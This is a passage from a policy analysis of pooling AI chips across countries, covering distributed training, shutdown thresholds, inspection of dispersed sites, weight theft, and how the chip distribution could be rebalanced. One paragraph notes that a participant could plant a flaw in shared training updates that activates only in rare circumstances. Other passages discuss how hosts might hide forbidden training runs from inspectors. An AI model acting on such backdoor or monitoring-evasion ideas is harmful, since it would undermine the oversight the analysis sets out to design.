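Reinforcement learning, now a large part of training, is easier to divide among sites, but dividing it makes the model harder to keep secret. The model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and the developers adjust the weights to favour the better ones. Distant sites can generate attempts with a slightly outdated model while others update it. In INTELLECT-2, which used more than 800 machines, generating attempts took four times as much computing as the updates. But the machines that generate attempts have to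 run the model, so a pool would have to give their hosts complete copies, or split the model among them and accept slower answers.

### Leaving the run, or joining forces

In ordinary training, every participant must finish a step before the next can begin. During the training of Llama 3 405B, Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, and the cluster had to recover after each one. If a pool worked the same way, any host could leave to stop a run it disliked. This would reassure governments that feared what the others were building, but it would expose the pool to the same blackmail as a low shutdown quorum would.

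Google's newer method lets the members choose how much power each host has over a training run. A central program combines the updates once it has received them from at least K of the M groups of chips. Withdrawing any one group halts the run if K equals M, while a run with K set at 1 continues as long as one group remains. In a test with eight groups of unequal speed, waiting for all of them reduced useful working time to 84%, while setting K at 1 with a short grace period kept it at 100%. A pool with eight hosts might set K at six, so that the run would stop only if three hosts left.

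Like any off switch, this threshold is only as secure as the machines that enforce it, because whoever controls the computers running the central program could change K. With data parallelism, a host that left would stop the others' training but could continue training its own copy at home, more slowly. Only splitting the weights among the hosts would stop the departing host's training too.

A host could also stay in the run and send bad updates. Covenant AI faced this problem because it accepted participants it didn't know. Its software tested samples of their updates to see whether they improved the model, and limited how much any one contribution could change it. A pool could do the same, but testing for general improvement might miss a flaw that a host planted to activate only in rare circumstances.

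The methods that let hosts cooperate on an approved run would also let them combine seized chips. In the earlier example, ten hosts hold 150,000 chips each, so any four together exceed the cap of 480,000. If training across separate sites wasted a third of their computing power, their 600,000 chips would do the work of 400,000, which is under the cap. Google's results suggest that the real loss could be close to zero. Negotiators should therefore assume that colluding hosts can use all their chips as one cluster, wherever the chips are. For the same reason, distance between a country's sites would give little protection against its own government.

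Restricting the cables wouldn't help much either, because a host that needs only a few gigabits per second can probably find another connection. If hosts had to exchange gradients at every step, they would need high-capacity links, and the monitoring body could route all of those through places where it could cut them. The pool's own engineers would also have spent years learning how to train across borders, and some of them would work for the hosts.

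Secret training outside the pool is a different problem. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that link their own data centres from volunteers who train over the internet. Large data centres are hard to hide, and volunteer networks are still small. In late 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest active volunteer network was about 300 times slower than a leading data centre. Training runs on such networks had been growing about twentyfold each year, but Epoch AI thought they were unlikely to match the biggest runs this decade. MIRI argues that a secret network large enough to matter would need tens of thousands of locations and technicians to visit them, so chip tracking, whistleblowers and inspections would probably expose it.

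### One large site or several smaller ones

To complete a run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, a pool would need about 1.45 million H100-equivalents, three times the country cap in this example. Putting them all in one place would be simplest for engineers and inspectors, but a host that seized them could complete a dangerous run in ten days and would also have the approved model. A single site would be safe only with a much faster response to seizure or a reliable off switch in the chips.

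Eight hosts could instead hold about 181,000 chips each. One host alone would need 80 days for the dangerous run and any two would need 40, so the arrangement would withstand collusion between two hosts. With data parallelism, every host would have the weights, and the sanctioned run would take between 100 days, if Google's results hold at this scale, and 150 days, if the older estimate is right. If the members split the model and achieved only Pluralis's 63% efficiency, the run would take about 160 days, a modest delay to prevent any one host from having the whole model.

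A third arrangement would concentrate training at one site and spread inference across the other host countries. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* proposes a similar arrangement, in which countries share the cost of training at a few core facilities but each keeps its own capacity to run the finished model. In a pool of five million chips, the training site would have 29%, and eight other countries could hold about 444,000 each. A seizure by the training host would not be decisive on the relative test, because the host would have fewer chips than the others combined. It would still be decisive on the absolute test, because the host could finish a dangerous run in ten days. The inference hosts would also need working copies of the model.

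The members could also accept a slower run. A training site at the cap of 480,000 chips would need 300 days to finish. No company in a race would tolerate that, but it might be acceptable if the agreement had stopped the company's rivals too. A slower run would not solve the custody problem, because after 30 days the host would have a model that had received a dangerous amount of training, and 270 more days to take it. The cap might also have to fall during the run as algorithms improved.

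If the members want training runs above the size that governments consider dangerous, splitting the model among several hosts is therefore the best of these options. The largest public demonstration by Pluralis used a model with 8.6 billion parameters, so the members would need to try the method on much larger harmless models before relying on it. Until it worked, it would be safer to keep approved runs below the dangerous size. Each host could then complete a run alone in less than 30 days, and the sites wouldn't need to work together.

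## Whether dispersal weakens monitoring

The caps, shutdown rules and training arrangements described above work only if inspectors know where the pooled chips are and what they are being used for. Pooling was meant to make that possible, so spreading the chips out again could undo much of the benefit, depending on how the members do it. Moving a large site to another country doesn't change the number of buildings inspectors have to watch, but splitting it into five adds four more.

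### What inspectors gain from having few sites

The simplest kind of monitoring needs no new technology. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart describe a register where owners list their chips and their locations. Inspectors visit to check that a random sample is present, then use cameras and gate checks to make sure nobody removes any. Every building needs its own cameras, gate checks and staff, so a monitoring body that covers only a few buildings can watch each one closely.

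Inspectors can also stay on site all the time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspection as usable today, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and that visits cannot provide continuous monitoring. One reason to have someone on site is that AI chips often fail, and a technician replacing one could tamper with the monitoring equipment. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, identifies a need for an inspector to oversee such work, and for more research on how much this would slow the site down.

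A site that works alone needs only modest connections to the outside. Scher and Thiergart think that limiting the data that can enter or leave a group of chips, for example 128 of them, is a promising approach. The group could still answer users' questions, but it could not exchange gradients fast enough to join a large training run efficiently. Cameras could confirm that nobody had rewired it. But if the members train one model across several countries, the sites need the fast connections that this limit would rule out.

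Inspectors can also look for undeclared chips by comparing the electricity a building uses with what its declared chips should need. Scher and Thiergart expect this to be difficult where a building mixes old and new chips, or AI chips with ordinary servers. A few large sites built for the pool could avoid both kinds of mixing, but existing data centres often can't. In the draft, Scher and colleagues discourage mixing AI chips with other kinds, but accept that separating them might be more trouble than monitoring them together.

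### More countries, more sites or smaller sites

Scher and Thiergart favour concentrating chips in fewer countries, so that fewer governments have to take part for an agreement to work. They also favour using fewer facilities within each country, because the monitoring body would have fewer places to bring up to the required standard. They don't put a number on either benefit.

In the most favourable case considered in one analysis, inspectors might need to watch only the world's 50 largest data centres. The analysis treats a much larger number as more likely, because a state could link 20 sites of 5,000 H100s for a forbidden run that would otherwise need 100,000 in one place. Even if this cost 30% more, a government could afford it. MIRI also warns that close monitoring of large data centres gives would-be cheats a reason to use many small ones.

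*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) separates checking the declared uses of chips from looking for undeclared ones. Spreading the pool across more host countries or sites mainly makes its declared chips harder to check, but allowing small sites could also make secret clusters harder to find.

Koopmanschap and Barten explain why larger data centres are easier to spot. A building with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs cooling towers or large water-cooled plant, which look odd on a building that small. A building with 1,000 can use air-cooled units like those on a hospital or supermarket. A hundred fit in a 12-metre container. They cite estimates that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 100 kilowatts.

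Licensing hundreds of small sites would make a secret cluster harder to spot, even though inspectors would have the address of every declared site. The lorries, spare parts and technicians that serve the secret cluster would look normal. If the agreement instead allowed only large sites, any small cluster an intelligence agency found outside them would be a breach.

Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about chips that are already under control. They think the system still works when a violation needs fewer chips, because inspectors can monitor each chip individually. It does become more expensive, since more people are then able to cheat.

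### Twenty teams and a hundred sites

Suppose the pool contains two million H100-equivalents. The monitoring body could send 20 teams to visit sites at random, or station 20 people permanently at each site.

| Arrangement of the pool | Resident staff | Chance that a team visits a given site in one round | Reliably visible to satellites |
|---|---|---|---|
| **20 sites of 100,000 in one country** | 400 | 100% | Yes |
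| **20 sites of 100,000 in 20 countries** | 400 | 100% | Yes |
| **100 sites of 20,000 in 20 countries** | 2,000 | 20% | Yes |
| **2,000 sites of 1,000 in 20 countries** | 40,000 | 1% | No |

Spreading the same sites across 20 countries instead of one changes nothing in the table. With 100 sites instead of 20, the teams can reach only one site in five each round. If a round takes a week and the teams pick sites at random, a given site has a 41% chance of going four weeks without a visit and an 11% chance of going ten. A fixed rota would guarantee a visit every five weeks, but the host would know when to expect it.

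Infrequent visits matter less than these figures suggest if a forbidden run takes a long time. With 100 sites in 20 countries, each host has five sites and 100,000 chips. A host would need all of its chips for 145 days to complete a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The teams would have a 68% chance of visiting at least one of the five sites in any one week, so they would almost certainly visit several times over 20 weeks. Using smaller sites also means that a cheating host has to conceal the run in more buildings.

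Inspection visits could miss a violation, because a host with an hour's notice could pause the forbidden run and load a permitted one. Inspectors would therefore depend on sealed equipment that recorded each site's power use and network traffic between visits. Scher and Thiergart think making enough sensors for millions of chips could take from many months to a couple of years, but the number of sensors depends mainly on the number of chips, which dispersal doesn't change.

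Nor does dispersal add much to the work of counting. If m of a site's N chips are missing and inspectors check n at random, the chance that they notice is about

1 − (1 − m/N)^n

To have a 95% chance of noticing that 1,000 chips are missing from a site of 100,000, inspectors must check about 300 randomly chosen chips. At a site of 20,000, the same loss is a larger share of the total, so 59 checks are enough. A pool of 2 million chips therefore needs about 6,000 checks whether it is split among 20 sites or 100, and the extra work of inspecting more sites is mostly travel. These figures assume that a host can't fake a chip's identity.

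Small losses are easier to dismiss in a dispersed pool. If 50 chips are missing from each of 100 sites, every shortage might look like a clerical error, but the missing chips would be enough to build one of the 5,000-chip clusters that worry Scher and Thiergart. The monitoring body would need to add up unexplained losses across all the sites.

The table probably overstates the resident staff that 100 sites would need, because a small site needs fewer inspectors than a large one. But a site a fifth the size needs more than a fifth of the inspectors, because every site has a gate. Staffing one post day and night takes at least four people, since a week has 168 hours and a person works about 40 of them. Suppose each site needs ten people whatever its size, plus one for every 10,000 chips. The 20 large sites would still need 400 people, and the 100 smaller ones would need 1,200.

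Resident inspectors are most valuable when something looks wrong. If each site has one unexplained camera or network failure a year, a monitoring body with 100 sites must deal with about two a week. A resident inspector can check the site immediately. Without one, the body must either send a team or wait, and a host could disguise the first hours of a seizure as another fault. The resulting delay would add to the response time on which the country caps depend.

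### What nuclear inspections cost

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, has long inspected dispersed sites. According to the IAEA, almost 850 people do this work, and its operations divisions cover more than 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. In 2023, the agency carried out 3,136 field verifications and spent 14,302 days in the field, an average of about 11 days per location. The total includes days spent on inspections, checks of a facility's design and visits under the agency's wider access rights (IAEA, 2024).

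IAEA inspectors are far from permanently present at the sites they monitor, and the agency fills the gaps with equipment. In 2023 it maintained 1,376 surveillance cameras and verified 26,000 seals. The IAEA reports that its 2022 budget for this work was €152 million, plus €26 million from outside the regular budget. Per location, it has roughly €137,000 and two-thirds of an employee. A resident team of 20 would be about 30 times the current staff per location.

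Finding enough inspectors would probably be much harder than paying for them. The IAEA spent about €207,000 per employee in 2022, including equipment and laboratories. At that rate, 400 resident inspectors would cost about €83 million a year and 2,000 would cost about €415 million. Two million H100s would cost around $62 billion at 2025 prices, so even the larger staff would cost less than 1% of that each year. But each inspector would have to understand AI data centres, agree to be posted to one and be acceptable to rival governments.

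The IAEA reports that the amount of nuclear material and the number of facilities keep increasing. Its monitoring budget rose by only about 9% between 2019 and 2022, before allowing for inflation, and its staff numbers were about the same in both years. Days spent in the field rose by 9% between 2019 and 2023, and the number of facilities monitored remotely rose from 140 in 2019 to 159 in 2022. These figures suggest that an inspectorate can absorb some growth without hiring in proportion. They don't show the cost of one more site, because the agency's methods and prices also changed.

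The number of countries is a poor guide to the IAEA's workload. By mid-2025, 191 states had inspection agreements with the agency, but 99 of them had a simplified arrangement meant for states with little nuclear material. Monitoring many jurisdictions is difficult because inspectors have different rights in different places. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) lists 47 states that had not yet brought into force the additional protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. Another 13 states, some of which may be among the 47, still used an old version of the simplified arrangement that suspends the agency's right to inspect, and the agency can no longer reach a conclusion about them. An AI agreement with 20 hosts should give inspectors the same rights in all of them from the start, because a host that already has its chips has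 little reason to grant more access later.

The IAEA also saves effort by estimating how long a state would take to obtain enough material for a bomb by each possible route, and inspecting the shorter routes more often. An AI monitoring body could not easily do the same. The IAEA's shortest category is two years or less, whereas a host with 480,000 chips could complete a dangerous training run in 30 days, so every large site in the pool would need the most intensive inspection. If dispersal left each host with far fewer chips, a training run would take longer, and inspectors could in principle visit less often. But they would have to be confident that several hosts weren't working together.

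### Large sites in several countries

Members can place the sites in different countries and still keep most of the benefits of consolidation, as long as the sites are large. A dispersed pool might even have fewer sites than a supposedly consolidated one. The MIRI draft would leave today's large data centres where they are, and those could easily outnumber the sites in a pool built from scratch in 20 countries.

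Harack and colleagues support part of this case. They propose that two rivals use a neutral data centre, preferably in a state not strongly aligned with either, to test whether each other's AI systems comply with an agreement without seeing each other's secrets. Both would inspect the hardware, and nothing would enter or leave unless both agreed. Such centres could also do large-scale training and inference, and bigger ones would reduce the cost of monitoring because the members would need fewer of them. But they also see advantages in having several centres in different countries. Each could provide an independent check in a disputed case, and no host could extract concessions by threatening to shut down its own centre. Harack and colleagues write mainly about small facilities that test compliance and mention multiple hosts only briefly, but the point fits a large pool well.

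Dispersal would still make some monitoring harder. If the equipment that tests an AI model is in the same building as the model, the data never has to leave. The members of a dispersed pool would have to install such equipment at every site or send sensitive data to a shared site. They might also be tempted to use existing buildings in the new host countries, and Harack and colleagues warn that checking every inch of an old building would use up some of the savings from reusing it.

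Using more host countries also means that more governments can obstruct inspectors. Without using force, a host can refuse entry to particular inspectors, keep out their equipment and monitor the signals that leave the site. If each of 20 hosts had an independent 5% chance of obstructing inspectors in a given year, the chance that at least one did so would be 64%, but inspectors would usually lose sight of only a twentieth of the pool. With a single host, obstruction would be much less frequent, but inspectors would lose sight of the whole pool when it happened.

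The members could make obstruction riskier by staffing each site partly with citizens of the host's main rivals, who would have good reason to report what they saw. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that the usefulness of some checks depends on how many accomplices a cheat has and how loyal they are. A host that misused five sites would need more accomplices than a host that misused one. Hosts might object, as Moscow did in 1946, that foreign inspectors could learn too much about their country. Dispersal wouldn't reduce that exposure, but it would make it more equal, since every host would have foreigners in its data centres and its own citizens in other hosts' data centres.

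A government that hosted a site would also learn how the monitoring works. It could see what inspectors check there and use that to judge how far to trust their reports from other countries. Harack and colleagues add that a state has more confidence in a facility on its own territory, because it can make sure nobody there is stealing its data or interfering with its work. But 20 governments would also learn where the cameras don't reach. The monitoring body could vary the equipment and routines from site to site, though this would require more training and make its results less consistent.

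### Theft and sabotage

Theft is a more serious drawback of dispersal than inspectors' salaries, at least for an AI model's weights, since a thief needs only one copy. If each site had a complete copy and a spy had a 1% chance of stealing it in a year, the chance of at least one theft that year would be 18% with 20 sites and 63% with 100. Scher and Thiergart recommend keeping a dangerous model's weights in few places for this reason, and because nobody can monitor how people use the weights once they leak.

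The risk of theft depends on whether each site needs a complete copy of the model. In the arrangement from the last section, a model is split into four parts and two hosts hold each part, so a spy would have to steal four different parts. If each site had the same 1% annual chance of theft and the attempts were independent, the chance of a spy getting all four in a year would be about one in six million. That figure is far too optimistic, because one intelligence agency could attack all eight sites and might use the same software flaw at each. Even so, eight sites with parts of a model can be much safer than one site with all of it. Sites that serve users would usually still need complete copies.

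Inspectors are another risk. Scher and Thiergart suggest that those who see a developer's code might have to live on site for a time, with limited contact with their home country. A monitoring body might find 50 people willing to do this, but probably not 2,000. It could reduce the problem by limiting code reviews to a small group and having most resident inspectors watch only the doors, cameras and power meters.

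Dispersing the chips would give the members more sites to guard, but they would lose less to sabotage or theft at any one site because each would hold fewer chips.

### When the loss is small and when it is serious

Under the example caps given earlier, a pool of ten million chips would need at least 21 hosts. If each host kept its 476,000 chips on one site, the staffing rule of ten people per site plus one per 10,000 chips would require about 1,210 resident inspectors. The same 21 sites would need just as many inspectors if they were all in one country. If the members also limited each site to 100,000 chips, every host would need five sites, and the total would rise to 2,050 inspectors.

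By this measure, the country cap requires no extra inspection staff and the site cap requires 70% more. The extra staff may be justified by the protection against a fire or an armed faction. A host could reduce the increase by placing its five sites close enough together to share specialists and spare equipment, and the IAEA already considers the distance between facilities when it plans inspections. Sites within an hour's drive of each other would give some protection against a fire, though less against a rebellion.

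Dispersal would seriously weaken monitoring if the members used thousands of small sites, linked them all for joint training and relied on occasional visits. Inspectors could not then limit the data passing between sites, and would struggle to tell secret clusters from licensed ones. The members could prevent some of this by setting a minimum site size as well as a maximum. With a minimum of 10,000 H100-equivalents, every declared site would be large enough for satellites to see, and any smaller cluster of pooled chips would be a breach. A host with a cap of 480,000 H100-equivalents could still choose to have anywhere from five to 48 sites.

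## Moving from today's concentration to a balanced distribution

The limits worked out so far describe a finished pool, and today's chips are far too concentrated to meet them. The United States hosts roughly 30 times the example country cap of 480,000 H100-equivalents. Any agreement to balance the distribution would have to start from there, and it could fail before the transition is complete.

### Where the chips are now

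Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives the best current estimate of where AI chips end up, based on customs records and production data. It reports that 72% of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share is rising. It was 60–63% between 2022 and 2024, 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch AI's yearly figures as repeated in Banyan Hill's investment newsletter, *Chart of the Week*.

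Another set of figures gives the United States 74%, China 14% and Europe 6%. It probably comes from an older Epoch AI dataset of large GPU clusters, which gave similar shares in May 2025. The two datasets count different things, so the lower figure for China is not evidence that its share has fallen.

China's total is particularly uncertain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes two separate estimates, one from the supply of chips and one from the needs of Chinese AI models. Both came to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including chips that Chinese companies use remotely in other countries, but ChinaTalk is confident in the figure only to within an order of magnitude.

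The three largest data centres that Epoch AI tracks are all American. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts Amazon and Anthropic's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, first in November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts. If its chips were as efficient as those OpenAI was using in 2025, it would hold about 900,000 H100-equivalents, nearly twice the example cap for a whole country. Microsoft's site in Wisconsin should be more than twice that size by 2028. By contrast, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the second-largest American site.

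### How much would have to move

Companies could reduce the American share by shipping existing chips abroad, or by leaving those chips in place and sending new ones elsewhere. The table assumes that the United States has 72% of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. The last column shows how long the second approach would take if every new chip went to another country and the world's stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year, the latest rate in Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

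| Target for the US share | Chips to ship abroad | Or new chips to install abroad | Time needed for the new chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One-half** | 4.4 million | 8.9 million | 5 months |
| **One-third** | 7.8 million | 23 million | 10 months |
| **One-fifth** | 10.5 million | 53 million | 16 months |

Sending new chips abroad takes more chips than moving existing ones, because the chips already in the United States still count towards the total. But it is probably easier. Companies need new buildings for new chips wherever they put them, whereas moving existing chips would leave empty data centres in the United States. The United States would also keep all the chips it already had.

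The times in the table are optimistic because they hold only if the United States receives no new chips. If it received a quarter of them, its share of the total would fall to one-half in eight months and one-third in 22 months, but would never fall to one-fifth. It now receives 78% of deliveries, and at that rate its share will keep rising.

Electricity could be a tighter limit than the supply of chips. At the efficiency of OpenAI's chips in 2025, the 53 million chips in the last row would need about 59 gigawatts, though newer chips would need less. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts Europe's AI capacity at 21 gigawatts by 2031, and lists large projects in other countries, excluding the United States and China, that total almost 24 gigawatts. Even if companies completed all of this, the total would be almost 45 gigawatts, which is less than the 59 needed.

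The number of hosts needed to pass the absolute test also depends on the size of the stock. If the stock grew 2.6-fold in 2026, the world would have more than 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year. Pooling them all would take about 110 hosts under the example cap, compared with 42 for the 20 million used earlier.

### What happens if growth stops first

If an agreement limited chip production before redistributing any chips, as the draft by Scher and colleagues would allow, the distribution would become much harder to change. If the total stayed constant, the only new chips would be replacements. Very few chips would be due for replacement, because when a stock grows 2.6-fold a year, more than 60% of it is less than a year old.

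If every chip lasts exactly five years and every replacement goes abroad, only about 2% of the chips would retire in the first year and 6% by the end of the second. The American share would take almost four years to fall to one-half and more than four and a half to fall to one-fifth. Negotiators who want both a limit on production and a balanced distribution should therefore steer new chips abroad before the limit takes effect, or require some existing chips to move.

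If existing chips move, the agreement has to specify which ones. The United States could meet a target in H100-equivalents by sending away its oldest chips, but newer chips are better at running AI models than their peak computing power suggests. Epoch AI estimates that in the year to mid-2026, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, while peak 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6-fold. A country that kept the newest chips could have half the peak computing power but well over half the capacity to run AI agents.

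### Does dispersal spread the danger?

The strongest objection to dispersal is that it would give dangerous equipment to countries that never had it. Each new host would get hundreds of thousands of chips, about half a gigawatt of electricity to run them, and engineers who knew how to use them. It would keep all three if the agreement collapsed. Governments have tried hard to stop uranium enrichment plants from spreading to more countries, but this plan would deliberately spread equipment that raises a similar concern.

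The country cap is meant to address this objection. But if algorithms improve faster than members lower the cap, every host at the cap becomes dangerous at about the same time. Other governments would then have 21 countries to worry about if there were 21 hosts, compared with two if the chips were in the United States and China.

More hosts could also mean more smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, which exceeds the example cap. China recorded importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded exporting only $0.6 billion to China. Inspectors with a list of the pool's chips would probably notice losses on that scale, but they would have to keep checking in every host country.

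One reply is that countries without a share won't accept being left out. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a think-tank paper on the abandoned American export caps, argues that restricting countries such as India and Malaysia could push them towards an alternative set of AI technologies led by China. It calls it naive to think they would "meekly accept dependency" (CSIS, 2025). An excluded country might buy smuggled chips, try to make its own, or attack the pool.

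This reply is only partly convincing. Few countries could make their own chips, given how concentrated the industry is. Even Huawei, with China's resources behind it, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, according to Epoch AI. Many more countries could attack the pool, as Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres showed, but Iran was fighting a war, not protesting about its share of the world's chips. And many governments might be satisfied with guaranteed access to AI models over the network. Hosting would mainly appeal to those that feared being cut off.

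The choice of hosts affects how much the danger spreads. Britain, Germany and Japan, once leading supercomputing countries, now play marginal roles in AI computing, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). They already have experts and large electricity grids, so hosting chips would teach them relatively little. But they are also close American allies, and Beijing might count them as part of an American bloc. Choosing hosts that limit the spread of danger would therefore often do little to reassure a rival. A mixed group would be a reasonable compromise, with each newcomer kept well below the cap until members had seen how it treated inspectors.

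### Why the United States might refuse

Many American officials think their country is in a race and computing power is its main advantage. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, as saying that the United States is only six to nine months ahead of China, so "every month counts". It puts American computing power at about 16 times China's. The customs estimate implies about seven times, perhaps because it counts chips by location and includes smuggled ones.

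A lot of money is also at stake. Epoch AI estimates that investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking came to 1.4% of American GDP in the first quarter of 2026. A government that sent most new chips abroad would have to explain to construction workers and local mayors why new data centres were going to other countries, such as Brazil.

Other countries could make the agreement more attractive in several ways.

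- They could let the United States keep its existing chips, and ask only for a larger share of new ones.
- American companies could own and run many of the foreign sites, and so keep much of the revenue. The monitoring body would still have to limit each company's share of the pool.
- China could open its data centres to inspection. The range in the estimate of smuggled chips alone is 1.3 million H100-equivalents, nearly three times the example cap, so Washington would learn a lot from an accurate count.

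The inspections would probably be the most valuable of these, because the United States can't buy them with its own chips or money. Washington might also accept a smaller share of the world's chips if China's share didn't grow much. If the United States held one-third of the chips and China held 10%, the United States would still have more than three times as many as its main rival, but no longer more than everyone else combined. China would have less reason to agree, particularly if American allies hosted most of the rest.

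### Why the halfway stage may be the least stable

If half of a 20-million-chip pool were still in the United States and ten other countries hosted a million each, any of the ten could complete a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in about two weeks. Before the transition, only the United States, China and perhaps a few others could have done so. At the halfway point, eleven hosts could, and the number would fall to zero only when the chips were spread over 42 hosts.

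The agreement could avoid this by holding every newcomer to the cap from the first day. Housing half the pool would then take 21 new hosts, and only the United States would be above the limit. But the newcomers would be accepting a restriction that the strongest member did not yet meet, much as the Soviet Union was asked to do in 1946.

If the leader distrusts the agreement and knows when it will lose its majority of the chips, it has a reason to seize the ones it hosts shortly before then. It could also stop sending chips abroad and blame a dispute over inspections. Other hosts, expecting either move, might act first by seizing the chips they host.

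A shorter transition would leave less time for these problems to arise. Members could spend a year or two building the new sites and inspecting them while empty, then fill them all over a few months. The agreement would need to fix the delivery dates so that the United States could not delay deliveries by declaring itself dissatisfied. The leader's temptation would remain, but the new hosts would hold large numbers of chips only briefly before the distribution was balanced.

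### American chips in the Gulf

The United States is already putting some of its most valuable chips in another country. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (May 2025) announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, starting with a 1-gigawatt data centre. G42, a state-backed Emirati company, leads the project with American partners. At the efficiency of OpenAI's chips in 2025, the first gigawatt would power about 900,000 H100-equivalents, and the full campus about 4.5 million. A government that seized the first 900,000 could complete the run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 16 days.

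The safeguards mainly concern who may receive the chips. An American rule of July 2026 lets G42 and its subsidiary Core42 buy advanced chips without a licence until 6 April 2027, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls* (2026). Eight American companies, including Microsoft and OpenAI, can also send chips to their Emirati projects without a licence, but most other buyers in the country still need one. To keep its status after 6 April, G42 must become an American company or get new approval from the Commerce Department. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) reports that export-control experts had never seen such a condition and didn't know how G42 could meet it.

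These rules give Washington a good deal of influence over future deliveries, but they would be much less useful once the chips were installed. Making G42 an American company would strengthen the American legal claim to the chips, but the Emirati army could seize them just as easily. American companies supply much of the software and could probably delay the use of seized chips by withholding it.

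The UAE nevertheless has strong reasons not to take the chips. It relies on American military protection and has promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States. Its investment fund MGX has backed OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and Core42 is expanding a data centre in New York State from 18 to 60 megawatts. The American government could freeze these assets, as Western governments froze Russia's reserves. They are a kind of collateral, and a better kind than chips, because the American government couldn't use shares in Anthropic to train a model. The threat of losing them might still not deter the Emirati government if it thought that superintelligence was weeks away.

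For now, the greater danger is an attack by a third country. Iran's strikes came in March 2026, and in September Amazon said it could not restore data stored in only one of its Emirati zones. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports that the UAE is rethinking the 5-gigawatt campus and will probably divide it among several sites. Dividing it would reduce the damage from a single missile, but not the risk of a seizure by the Emirati government.

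The Gulf projects show that an American government will put a very large number of chips in a rich, friendly country if American companies stay involved. They are weaker evidence that it would do so to create a balance of power. A host would be independent only if Washington couldn't easily control it, and the July rule is an attempt to keep control.

### What governments have agreed

In September 2026, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. In these statements, both governments describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits, though only Washington calls the subject "super intelligence", and neither mentions where chips should be located.

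The plans for the next round were also limited. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to discuss how to test advanced models before release and keep humans in command, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. Six days later, the United States restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

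Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Both sides promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). On the day of the meeting, Trump said that the United States opposed global rules that might constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

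By December 2026, neither the United States nor China had publicly proposed pooling chips or setting national shares. Governments negotiate over the location of AI chips mainly through export licences and investment deals, such as the one with the UAE. Malaysia has gone a little further towards the records that a pool would need. Its trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reports. The United States and China could start with a similar step by telling each other how many chips their largest data centres hold. The incident channel could also carry warnings about a seizure, if the two governments agreed to count a seizure as an incident.
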